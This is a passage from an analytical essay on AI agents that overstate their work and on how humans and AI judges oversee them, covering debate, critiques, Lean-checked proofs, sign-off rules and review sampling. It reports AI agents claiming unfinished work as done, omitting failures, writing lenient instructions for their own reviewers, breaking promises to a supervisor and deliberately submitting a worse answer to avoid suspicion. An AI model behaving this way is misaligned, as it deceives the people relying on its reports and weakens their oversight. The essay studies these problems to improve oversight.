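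They didn't repeat the human evaluations or rerun the programming task, where the cuts affected only about a third of the problem descriptions. So the original experiment is reasonable evidence about an extreme case, in which the scorer lacks the information needed to judge the answer. It is a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people, because the scorer usually has more information.

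### Models that side with their grader

Much current training uses an automated grader, such as a set of tests, instead of human ratings. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether models learn to aim for what the grader rewards, even when it conflicts with what their developers want. The study used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run.

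The researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and meeting transcripts. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task and made it promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, which it needed to complete the task.

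| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader wanted completion | Broke its promise when the grader wanted honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it read any of the documents. So believing that the grader wanted completion didn't make it less honest than usual, but believing that the grader wanted honesty made it much more honest. The gap was also much larger for the late version in a second test, where the model could get ahead by falsifying regulatory reports.

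Højmark and colleagues ran similar tests on neutral matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more often, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The trend was weak or unclear in some individual evaluations.

These results suggest a reason for overselling, since a model that follows its grader will make work look good if it believes that the grader judges by looks. But they don't show how often models oversell. The experiment measured whose preference the model followed, not whether its reports were accurate, and the same tendency produced honest behaviour when the model thought honesty would be rewarded. The versions of o3 also had no safety training, so they may have behaved worse than the product that OpenAI released. (In one transcript,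 the late version breaks its promise and finishes without telling the user, but the researchers picked that transcript by hand.)

### One user's experience with Claude

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives the fullest description of AI systems overselling their work in everyday use. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), he writes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often exaggerated what they had done, left out problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished.

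In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code and make it interruptible at various points. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. It added no way to interrupt the program and did no testing. The existing tests still passed because they were testing the old code. In its report, the agent described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it said it hadn't. He then told it to remove the old versions, and it again did only part of the job without saying so.

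Greenblatt found that a second AI, told to be critical and not to trust existing write-ups, gave a reasonable picture of the work in fairly simple cases. On harder work, write-ups sometimes persuaded the reviewer that an agent had achieved something it hadn't. This occasionally happened even when he had told the reviewer to look for that exact kind of cheating. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to softer reviews. Runs that cheated could also look better than runs that made real progress, so a favorable review was sometimes weak evidence that the work was good.

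This is one experienced user's account, not a measurement. Greenblatt often leaves agents to work alone for a long time on very hard tasks whose results are difficult to check. He expects far fewer problems when people work closely with an agent on ordinary software. He suspects the cause is training on tasks that graders can't check well, which would fit the theory. But he saw only the finished models and couldn't compare them with versions trained differently.

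Some commenters on LessWrong recognised the behaviour. One writes that several times a week Opus 4.6 breaks something, then blames the failing test on an older fault without checking. Another, who has used both Claude and OpenAI's GPT models extensively, found the problem much worse in Claude. People with such complaints are probably more likely to comment, so the number of complaints doesn't show how common the problem is.

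In one reply, a self-described AI company employee accepts that the problem is more common than they had thought, but still considers current models "pretty aligned" because they seem to follow crude habits that make work look good, rather than a strategy to deceive, and usually admit mistakes when asked. Greenblatt agrees with much of this, but is less sure that no model deliberately covers up its mistakes.

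Another commenter objects to Greenblatt's remark that he would call a human colleague who acted like this pathologically dishonest. The commenter argues that an AI model starts afresh on each task, so it may be less like one colleague who never learns than like a hundred junior staff who each make the same mistake once, and nobody would call all of them dishonest.

### Error, omission or deception?

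A misleading report can come from an error, an omission or deception. The agent that pushed its changes to the wrong repository and reported "Done" may have just made an error. Greenblatt's machine-setup agent is a clearer case of omission. It ran a script that failed and printed errors, then told him the task was complete. When he asked later, the agent said that the script had failed.

Deception is harder to define. Lang and colleagues, following earlier work, define it as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. By this definition, an agent that leaves out failures because training rewarded reports that omitted them is being deceptive, even if it has no conscious plan to deceive.

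There is less evidence of deception in the everyday sense of trying to mislead someone. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on a Claude Mythos model that obtained a task's answers without permission. It deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Greenblatt hasn't seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way. The closest case he saw involved a safeguard that let an agent stop only after it stated that it had completed a checklist. The agent sometimes made that statement falsely.

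Asking the agent directly can help to tell these apart. If it immediately admits that the script failed, the information was available and the report left it out. But this doesn't prove that the agent was hiding the failure, because the question may have prompted it to reread its record and notice the failure for the first time. The agent's written reasoning may not settle this either. One of the LessWrong commenters built a word game in which models learned to win points by insisting that obscure phrases were common, and they usually didn't mention this trick in their reasoning.

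Omitted failures raise ratings on average, unlike random errors. But training can turn random errors into a bias if overseers approve work when an error makes it look better and reject it when an error makes it look worse.

The figures for inaccurate agent reports from Yang and colleagues, Gong and colleagues and *AgentSWE* don't distinguish overselling from honest error, since an agent that wrongly believes it has finished will also claim completion. None of them compares a model before and after training, so they can't show how much of the inaccuracy comes from learning to please an overseer.

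### Will newer models oversell less?

Greenblatt estimates about a 70% chance that by April 2027 these problems will be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using AI, and about a 45% chance that they will be almost completely gone. Both estimates are for tasks as difficult for future models as his were for Opus 4.6. He is more confident that agents will stop quitting early than that they will stop overselling their work, and he expects similar problems to persist on work that even experts struggle to judge.

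AI companies have good commercial reasons to fix the overselling that customers notice. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic claimed improvements in many of the behaviours Greenblatt describes when it announced Claude Opus 4.7. Greenblatt is wary of such claims, because companies improve on the measures they already have, and models tend to behave worst on tasks at the limit of their abilities. When testers gave Claude Mythos Preview impossible tasks and clearly told it not to cheat, it still cheated about 20% of the time, much like earlier models.

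Other results from 2026 are mixed. Højmark and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. However, a model could cheat or be aware of a grader and still describe its finished work accurately. The cautious estimates that newer Claude models gave in Kanke's study were forecasts, not reports of finished work.

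Even an agent with no tendency to oversell could produce work that looks better than it is. Wei Dai, replying to Greenblatt, distinguishes AI that doesn't try hard to solve a problem from AI that tries hard but makes innocent mistakes. He suggests the mistakes could be more dangerous in AI safety research because they are harder to notice. If neither the agent nor the overseer can tell that a solution is wrong, the agent can report it honestly and get a high rating, and training on that rating will encourage more solutions like it.

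## Can scalable oversight make up for what the overseer does not see?

Scalable oversight methods help overseers evaluate work they couldn't fully check alone. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production, so the evidence comes mostly from experiments.

### Sandwiching

Researchers often test these methods with sandwiching, a design in which the model's ability at a task falls between a non-expert's and an expert's. The non-expert supervises the model, using whatever aid the researchers want to test. Experts who didn't help then judge the result.

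This design measures overrating directly because the non-expert and the experts judge the same work, with the experts' verdict as the reference. Running the test with and without the aid shows whether the aid brings the non-expert's judgment closer to the experts'. The test only works on tasks that some people can still judge, so it is only a proxy for overseeing AI that outperforms everyone.

In an early study of scalable oversight, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), people who questioned a chatbot before answering hard questions did better than either people or the chatbot alone. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the chatbot were less likely to be right. Participants may have done well overall by answering what they already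 knew and copying the chatbot on everything else, which only works while people know things the model doesn't.

In their own experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and an answer key took the place of the experts. The participants knew that the model, from 2023, was usually but not always right. They answered correctly 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after questioning the model. The model was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by always copying it.

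Everyone saw three questions that the model had got right and one that it had got wrong. In 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong, the person still ended up with the right answer. Together with the 71% overall accuracy, this gives approximate figures for how often people sided with the model:

| | Model right | Model wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 576 | 192 | 768 |
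| Person sided with the model | 473 (82%) | 120 (62.5%) | 593 (77%) |

People therefore overrated the model by only about two points, but accepted nearly two-thirds of its wrong answers. In 20 of the 72 successes, people did not have to catch a mistake, because the model argued for the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers asked it beforehand.

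### Breaking the work into parts

One kind of aid divides a task into pieces small enough to judge. Human or AI reviewers check each piece. Reviewers one level up read summaries of the pieces and check whether the pieces fit together correctly. The overseer at the top reads only the last level of review.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea before the work starts. A non-expert wants a website but can't specify it properly. An AI system splits the request into a tree of small decisions, asks the user to choose or rank options for each one, and updates the tree after every answer. The user can also say they don't care or don't know. The system then writes a full requirements document.

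Across 37 websites, the share of the user's requirements met by GPT-5's document rose from 0.503 with ordinary chat to 0.670 with the tree. That gain seems too large, because none of the scores for the document's five sections rose by more than 0.13. The true improvement is probably nearer 0.10. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share rose from 0.565 to 0.618. AI systems played the users, and an AI judge scored the documents. The method improves the instructions but doesn't check the finished work, so it can't catch an agent that ignores the instructions.

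Checking finished work in pieces can miss a fault in how the pieces fit together. The agent that pushed its changes to the wrong repository merged the code properly, passed the tests and completed the push. Only someone who compared the push's destination with the original request would have found the problem.

Suppose a report has ten parts, each 97% likely to be sound, and nine joins between them, each 99% likely to be sound. If faults are independent, about 33% of such reports contain at least one fault. If reviewers find and fix 80% of the faults inside the parts but don't check the joins, 14% of reports are still faulty, mostly because of the joins.

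Some pieces of a task are also no easier to judge than the whole. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant an experiment is to whether a new AI agent is scheming. Experts may disagree about this, and a wrong answer could undermine any safety assessment that relies on the experiment. Splitting a task still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but the paper calls it an open question how far that holds for this kind of research.

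Even if no single expert can judge a whole answer, experts can still rule out wrong answers. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from these partial judgments. Suppose each question has five possible answers, and an expert rules out one of the four wrong ones, chosen at random. If the AI picks the ruled-out answer 5% of the time, it probably picks each of the other three wrong answers equally often, because the ruled-out answer was chosen at random. The AI is then wrong 20% of the time and right 80% of the time. This gives the overseer an unbiased estimate of the AI's overall accuracy, but identifies only about a quarter of its mistakes.

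### AI-written critiques

In a critique, a second model lists what it thinks is wrong with the work, so the overseer can check the list instead of searching for faults. For example, if a critique had identified comments as the cause of the database fault, the trainee could have deleted the comments and run the program again.

But the critic has to find the fault first. In *Tampered ML* (2026), leading models compared pairs of proposals for machine-learning experiments that differed only in one planted flaw. They missed many of the flaws, and the order of the two proposals influenced their choices. They also favored specific detail, openness about procedure and conventional methods, even when the flaw was in those features. A critic with the same preferences would miss a fault that looks like good practice. Real reviewing is harder, because proposals can have several interacting weaknesses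 and the critic has no sound version to compare them with.

Recchia and colleagues tested a related aid in a second study. Participants read long answers by GPT-4 and could check them online, and half also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to check them. The guidance gave no overall advantage. After their research, both groups were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Incomplete comments similarly raised programmers' confidence in AI-written assertions. However, the guidance covered what to check rather than listing faults, and it came from the model that had written the answers. An independent critic might do better, although Greenblatt found that write-ups sometimes persuaded his separate AI reviewers too.

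### Debate

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a less informed judge picks the winner. Researchers often compare this with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer the researchers assign, which is wrong half the time. An overseer who reads an agent's report on its own work is much like the judge in consultancy, except that the agent chooses its own conclusion.

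*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested both with 507 people in five experiments. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. People chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, then chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

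| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One judge, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| One judge, debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Several judges, debate and a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Only the first and last gains were statistically significant. After a debate, individual judges were still wrong 42% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

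The advantage over consultancy is also less certain than the table suggests. The debate group started out lower, so it had more room to improve. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people. If those are the right sizes, the nine-point gap in final accuracy has a 95% interval of roughly −6 to 24 points. (The comparison of each group with its own starting point is stronger evidence for debate.)

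Voting helped people, but discussion could make results worse. In panels of similar AI judges, correct minorities abandoned their answer more often than incorrect minorities adopted the right one. Overall, AI judges gained less from debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Earlier experiments summarised by Carro and colleagues are more directly about missing detail. In studies from 2023 and 2024, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. In another 2024 study, where debaters had no such advantage, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. The difference makes sense, because an opponent who can see the text can quote the passage that the other side left out. Recchia and colleagues found something similar when they showed people the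 model's arguments for both answers. The arguments made no significant difference overall, but people were more accurate on the questions where the model was wrong.

Debate can still miss a fault that neither debater mentions, perhaps because both are copies of the same model and neither has noticed it. A judge may also be unable to tell which side is right about a technical point. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests of four oversight methods. Debate had the highest success rate in those tests, but all four methods worked less often as the overseen system became stronger.

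### How reliable are AI judges?

An overseer who uses an AI judge no longer reads the work and may see only a score. The oversight is then only as good as the judge, and recent studies of AI judges reach quite different conclusions.

The worst results come from medicine. In *CLExEval*, Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026) had clinicians score AI answers to rare diagnostic cases, then gave four AI judges the answers the clinicians had marked as failures. The judges also saw the full case, the scoring guide and the correct diagnosis.

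| AI judge | Failures approved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 of 142 (47.9%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 80 of 141 (56.7%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 126 of 142 (88.7%) |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical model | 138 of 138 (100%) |

In one case, an AI's reasoning included signs of a blockage at the outlet of the stomach, but its final answer was a blockage in the duodenum, the next section of the gut. The clinicians gave the diagnosis zero, while the AI judges gave it full marks. The judges could see the right answer, so missing detail can't explain the mistake. But all four judges are small or old models, and the test included only failures, so it doesn't show how often they reject sound answers.

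Stronger judges also disagreed with doctors in a second clinical study. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers from four AI systems to queries in the physicians' own specialties. Three leading models judged the same pairs. The models generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but not about the order of the rest.

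The four systems make six pairs. Based on the rank correlations for accuracy and four other qualities, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the physicians on the order of 4.4 of the six pairs on average, Claude Opus 4.8 on 3.8, and GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers, on 2.4. A random ordering would agree on three on average. Combining the judges didn't help, since the combination agreed on only 2.8.

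Some of these disagreements matter little. The physicians rated Claude and Gemini almost equally for accuracy, so a judge that swapped them wasn't necessarily wrong. The best-rated system was a specialised tool from OpenEvidence. OpenEvidence also ran the survey, and its platform supplied the main set of questions, so the tool's top rating should be treated with caution. But OpenEvidence's involvement doesn't explain why the judges ranked the other three systems differently.

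In law, a combination of AI judges was usually closer to expert opinion than a single expert was. *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) had three legal experts score 50 exam answers from 0 to 10. Three AI models also scored each answer, and the paper used the lowest of their scores. For each expert in turn, it checked whether the expert's score or the AI score was closer to the average of the other two experts' scores. The AI score was closer for 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers.

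Keeping the lowest of the judges' scores is a simple correction for overrating, because one lenient judge can't raise the mark. GPT-4o was the most generous of the models that Fan and colleagues checked for leniency, and it also gave the Polish appeal-board papers higher marks than the examining committee did. The judges had more help than most overseers could give them. They worked from professors' model answers and from instructions that two legally trained researchers had refined until they were satisfied with the results.

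Experts don't always agree, which limits how well any judge can match them. In *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), 50 people with advanced degrees and relevant expertise compared AI-written research reports, with five people judging each of ten pairs. A GPT-5.5 judge agreed with 68% of the individual verdicts, while two experts judging the same pair agreed 58% of the time.

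Because the experts disagreed with each other, even a judge that sided with the majority on every pair would have agreed with only 72% to 78% of their verdicts. So 68% is close to the best possible score. But there were only ten pairs, and the disagreement makes the experts' verdicts a weak standard. The test also can't detect overrating, because choosing the better of two reports doesn't show whether either is any good.

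An AI judge can therefore be as consistent as a human expert on one task but approve half of the failures on another. Giving it the right answer doesn't reliably fix this. An overseer would need to test the judge on the kind of work it will evaluate, including work with known faults.

### Seventeen million lines that nobody read

Mathematics now has a much more reliable way to check detail. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one that has passed an exhaustive check down to the basic rules of logic. A computer normally does the checking because there are so many steps. Lean is a language for writing such proofs and a program that checks them.

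On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line a second, day and night. By the next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) had certified the proof as correct.

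People still had to check which statement had been proved. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, shows how a short statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. An obvious way to write this in Lean lets the numbers be zero, which makes the statement false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as well formed, though nobody could prove it. A different mistake could make the Lean version of a hard theorem trivially true, and Lean would then accept a proof that established little.

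The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had vetted it. The project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) wrote it more than a year before the proof, so nobody had tailored it to suit the result. Two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the Mathlib statement exactly.

A theorem's statement also depends on its definitions, so changing the meaning of one word could change the whole theorem. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the 8,322 Mathlib files used in Sutherland's check were byte-for-byte identical to the official copies.

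A Lean file can declare an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof, so a proof could assume the claim it is supposed to establish. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

The checking program itself could still be wrong. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in newly found bugs in Lean's core and other proof checkers in 2026. People therefore ran the Riemann proof through several checkers that different teams had written in different programming languages. Breitner's own checker comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is consistent.

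After these checks, the overseer can judge whether the theorem is true just as well without reading the other 17 million lines. The overseer doesn't have to guess how many unseen steps are faulty, because the checker rejects the whole proof if any step fails. Ordinary review could not reach this standard. Even if reviewers missed a fault in only one line in a million, at random, the chance that all 17 million lines were free of missed faults would be about 1 in 24 million.

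An overseer who doesn't read the proof does miss out on understanding why the theorem is true. Rubinstein has posted a 265-page guide, written with AI help, but it is unfinished and relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't fully prove.

An overseer who hears only that "Lean checked it" can also overrate mathematical work. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to the Xena blog, the code for about 38 of the 290 doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. In another project, an AI system proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The definitions behind the Lean statement take up about 5,600 lines, and the blog's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the most complicated ones carefully.

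Other work can benefit in the same way if people can state exactly what they want, the statement is much easier to check than the work, and a program can check the work against it. Some software meets these conditions. For example, the function that returns the shared items of two lists has a short, complete specification, and a proof could cover every possible input, including those no tester thought of. But only 10% of the programmers who saw the faulty assertion about that function noticed that it was wrong, so even a short specification needs a careful expert to check it.

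A program can't fully check most legal advice, management decisions or research plans, because nobody can write down precisely what makes them good. For example, it can check whether a cited case exists, but not whether a lawyer should have asked the client another question.

### What a distant overseer needs

A distant overseer can judge well if something reliable inspects the detail and reports the faults it finds. In the ten-step example, 74% of tasks are sound. If a reviewer approves 95% of the sound tasks and 5% of the flawed ones, 98% of the approved work is sound. That share falls to 85% if the reviewer approves 48% of the flawed tasks, which is about the rate of the strictest judge in *CLExEval*. An overseer who assumes that all approved work is sound would overrate it by 2 percentage points in the first case and 15 in the second.

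The overseer's own mistakes also limit what oversight can guarantee. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If those rates are 20% and 10%, a false claim survives one check at most 30% of the time, and three independent checks at most 2.7% of the time. But if the same blind spot causes the error every time, three checks are no better than one. Shared blind spots may be why combining AI judges failed in the clinical study, and they are a good reason to use proof checkers built by different teams.

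The reviewer must also have nothing to gain from approving the work. If its developers train it on ratings from people who like good news, or if the agent under review writes the reviewer's instructions, it may approve more flawed work over time. The overseer would see only a rising approval rate, which better work would also produce.

Agents that write their own tests and report that the tests pass supply both the work and the check. The Riemann proof avoided this problem because Alpöge and Claude supplied neither the statement nor the checkers.

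## Who should sign off on an agent's output?

However good the checks are, someone has to decide whether to use the work. Signing off means formally approving the work and taking responsibility for its use. People tend to assume that whoever signs off could have recognised a fault, has inspected the detail and will answer for the consequences. The first depends on expertise, the second on how much of the detail the signer sees, and the third on their position, so one can easily be true without the others.

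### A lawyer who signed without reading

In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, an employment case before the California Court of Appeal, a lawyer drafted his client's briefs, used ChatGPT to improve the writing, and checked the result for errors with other AI tools. He filed the briefs without reading the final text. In the opening brief, 21 of the 23 quotations from earlier cases were fake.

In September 2025, the court fined him $10,000. It held that no filing should contain a citation, from AI or any other source, that the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified". Under this rule, the person who answers for a brief must also check its citations, and can't leave that to a colleague or a program.

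The lawyer was qualified to spot the fake quotations, since he only had to look them up. The other side's lawyers were equally qualified and had every reason to look for faults, but they apparently noticed the fakes only after the court raised the issue. The court refused to award them their legal fees. So several experts can handle a brief without any of them checking the detail that matters.

The duty to check citations is narrow, though. A lawyer could verify every citation and still sign a brief that omits the client's best argument.

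### Four people who could sign

An organisation that uses agents could ask for a signature from the user who commissioned the work, a domain expert, a manager or an independent reviewer. They tend to have different strengths:

| Signer | Can recognise a fault? | Has inspected the detail? | Answers for the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Knows what they wanted, but may not know the field | Often only the finished work or a summary | Often bears the consequences |
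| Domain expert | Usually the best at technical faults | Only if they have time | Sometimes only for their advice |
| Manager | Depends on their background | Rarely | Yes, within the organisation |
| Independent reviewer | Yes, if chosen for their expertise | Yes, if that is the job | Usually only for the review |

Users can catch faults that an expert would miss. When a coding agent pushed its changes to the wrong repository, the user noticed because they knew which pull request they wanted to update. But a chatbot user who needs legal advice may not know which facts a lawyer would ask about, so their approval is weak evidence that the advice is sound.

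A manager may be good at judging whether a quarter's work was worth the money, but that doesn't help much in deciding whether one contract is safe to sign. An independent reviewer has the least to gain from approving the work but costs the most, because they have to learn what the user wanted before they can judge whether the agent delivered it.

It seems sensible to let different people fill the three roles and to record who did what. For example, an expert could list what they inspected, and a manager could then decide whether that was enough. This is an inference from the evidence on expertise and missing detail. No experiment appears to compare the four signers on the same agent's work.

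The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of the Linux operating system, already records who takes responsibility for AI-assisted code and which tool was used. Under guidance on AI coding assistants added around the start of 2026, an AI agent may not add a "Signed-off-by" line to a change. The person submitting the change must review all the AI-generated code, add their own "Signed-off-by" line and take full responsibility. An "Assisted-by" line names the AI tool.

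The "Signed-off-by" line certifies that the submitter has the right to contribute the code under the project's licence, not that the code works. A "Reviewed-by" line records that a named person has done a technical review and knows of no problem that should keep the change out. These lines show who submitted the code and who reviewed it, but not how carefully anyone read it.

### What the EU's rule requires

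Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The EU has postponed this requirement through an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new application date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit.

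The article mostly covers what overseers must be able to do. Companies that build these systems must design them so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, interpret and override their output, stop them, and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on AI. Another article requires organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

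These rules cover the overseer's expertise and give them some power, but they don't generally require anyone to inspect each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border work. An agent that writes ordinary software would usually fall outside Article 14.

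### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has a more detailed approach, in which physicians inspect less as evidence accumulates. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. The system treats only adults without severe acne and can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

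| Stage | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Every prescription, before the patient gets it |
| 2 | The next 500 or so | Every prescription, after the AI has issued it |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A sample, after the AI has issued the prescriptions |

Accounts differ on how physicians review the prescriptions. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, one physician gives approval in the first stage, reviews are daily in the second, and a sample is reviewed weekly in the third. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which quotes the company's post, two physicians independently approve each prescription in the first stage, reviews are at least weekly in the second, and a 10% sample is reviewed each month in the third.

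To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. Meeting either numerical target is weaker evidence than it looks. If 10% of the AI's prescriptions were wrong, and physicians approved all the right ones and half of the wrong ones, they would still agree with the AI 95% of the time. Half is a pessimistic guess for physicians looking at acne, but programmers accepted incorrect assertions at about that rate.

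A first stage with no serious adverse events also reflects the work of the physicians, who can stop a dangerous prescription before it reaches a patient, so it doesn't show how safe the AI will be once they review prescriptions only afterwards. And if the true rate of serious harm were 1%, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none among 100 patients.

An earlier Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic, covers renewals of existing prescriptions and is more explicit about what physicians must inspect. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires physicians to evaluate whether each renewal is appropriate, whether the AI took an accurate medication history, how well it screened for drug interactions, and how good its questions and reasoning were. For the first 250 patients, physicians do this before the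 prescription goes out, and for the next 1,000 they do it afterwards. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The agreement makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for monitoring and running the system, and patients keep their right to sue. The physicians who inspect the system's output work for the company, which gives them a possible reason to be lenient. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the state has started an independent review.

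In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information about a case, a second physician reviewed it. One of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

The 97% agreement rate is generous because a second opinion could only raise it. No second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had approved, though one might have objected to some of them. The physicians also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a side effect, they might not have known to ask about it either.

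The AI was also sometimes too strict. When it declined to renew and passed a case to a physician, the physician called this overly cautious 31% of the time. Reviewers who looked only at approvals would have missed these cases.

The dispute over this pilot was largely about what physician review can justify. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter in which they called for the pilot's immediate suspension and complained that the state had told the board about the agreement only afterwards. The state refused to suspend the pilot because a physician was still reviewing every decision (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That defence is reasonable for the first phase, but it doesn't cover the later ones, when a patient may take the medicine before any physician sees the case.

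### What a clean sample can show

When nobody inspects every output, confidence in the work depends on the sample. Suppose a reviewer picks 59 of an agent's outputs at random, inspects them closely and finds no flaws. If 5% of the outputs were flawed, each pick would have a 95% chance of being sound, and the chance that all 59 were sound would be 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. The reviewer can therefore exclude a flaw rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence.

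To exclude a flaw rate of p, the reviewer needs the smallest n for which (1 − p)^n is at most 0.05. That is roughly 3/p. Stricter limits need far more work, and they also fail more agents that are quite good:

| Flaw rate to exclude | Outputs to inspect, all sound | Chance that an agent with 1% flaws passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 75% |
| 5% | 59 | 55% |
| 2% | 149 | 22% |
| 1% | 299 | 5% |

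If the reviewer finds one flaw among the 59 outputs, they can exclude only flaw rates above about 8%. To exclude rates above 5% with one flaw allowed, they would have to plan to review 93 outputs from the start. They can't keep adding outputs until the sample passes, because that gives a bad agent extra chances to pass.

For large volumes of work, the number of outputs inspected matters much more than the percentage. If a service inspects 10% of 1,000 prescriptions and all 100 are sound, that rules out a flaw rate above about 3%. If it inspects 10% of 100 prescriptions and all ten are sound, that only rules out a rate above about 26%. A new service with few patients should therefore inspect a larger share of its work than an established one.

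The calculation also assumes that the reviewer catches every flaw in the sample. If they miss half, 59 apparently sound outputs rule out only flaw rates of about 10% or more. The programmers who judged assertions caught 49% of the incorrect ones. A reviewer who caught flaws at that rate would need 121 apparently sound outputs to rule out a flaw rate of 5% or more. So the reviewer's expertise can matter as much as the size of the sample.

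The sample must be random because flaws tend to cluster. Suppose an agent produces 900 routine outputs, 1% of which are flawed, and 100 difficult ones, half of which are flawed. Overall, 5.9% are flawed. A reviewer who picks 59 routine outputs because they are quicker to read has a 55% chance of finding nothing wrong. With a random sample of 59, the chance is about 3%.

An agent that can tell which outputs someone will inspect could take more care with those. So neither the agent nor anyone who benefits from approval should choose which outputs to inspect or know the selection in advance.

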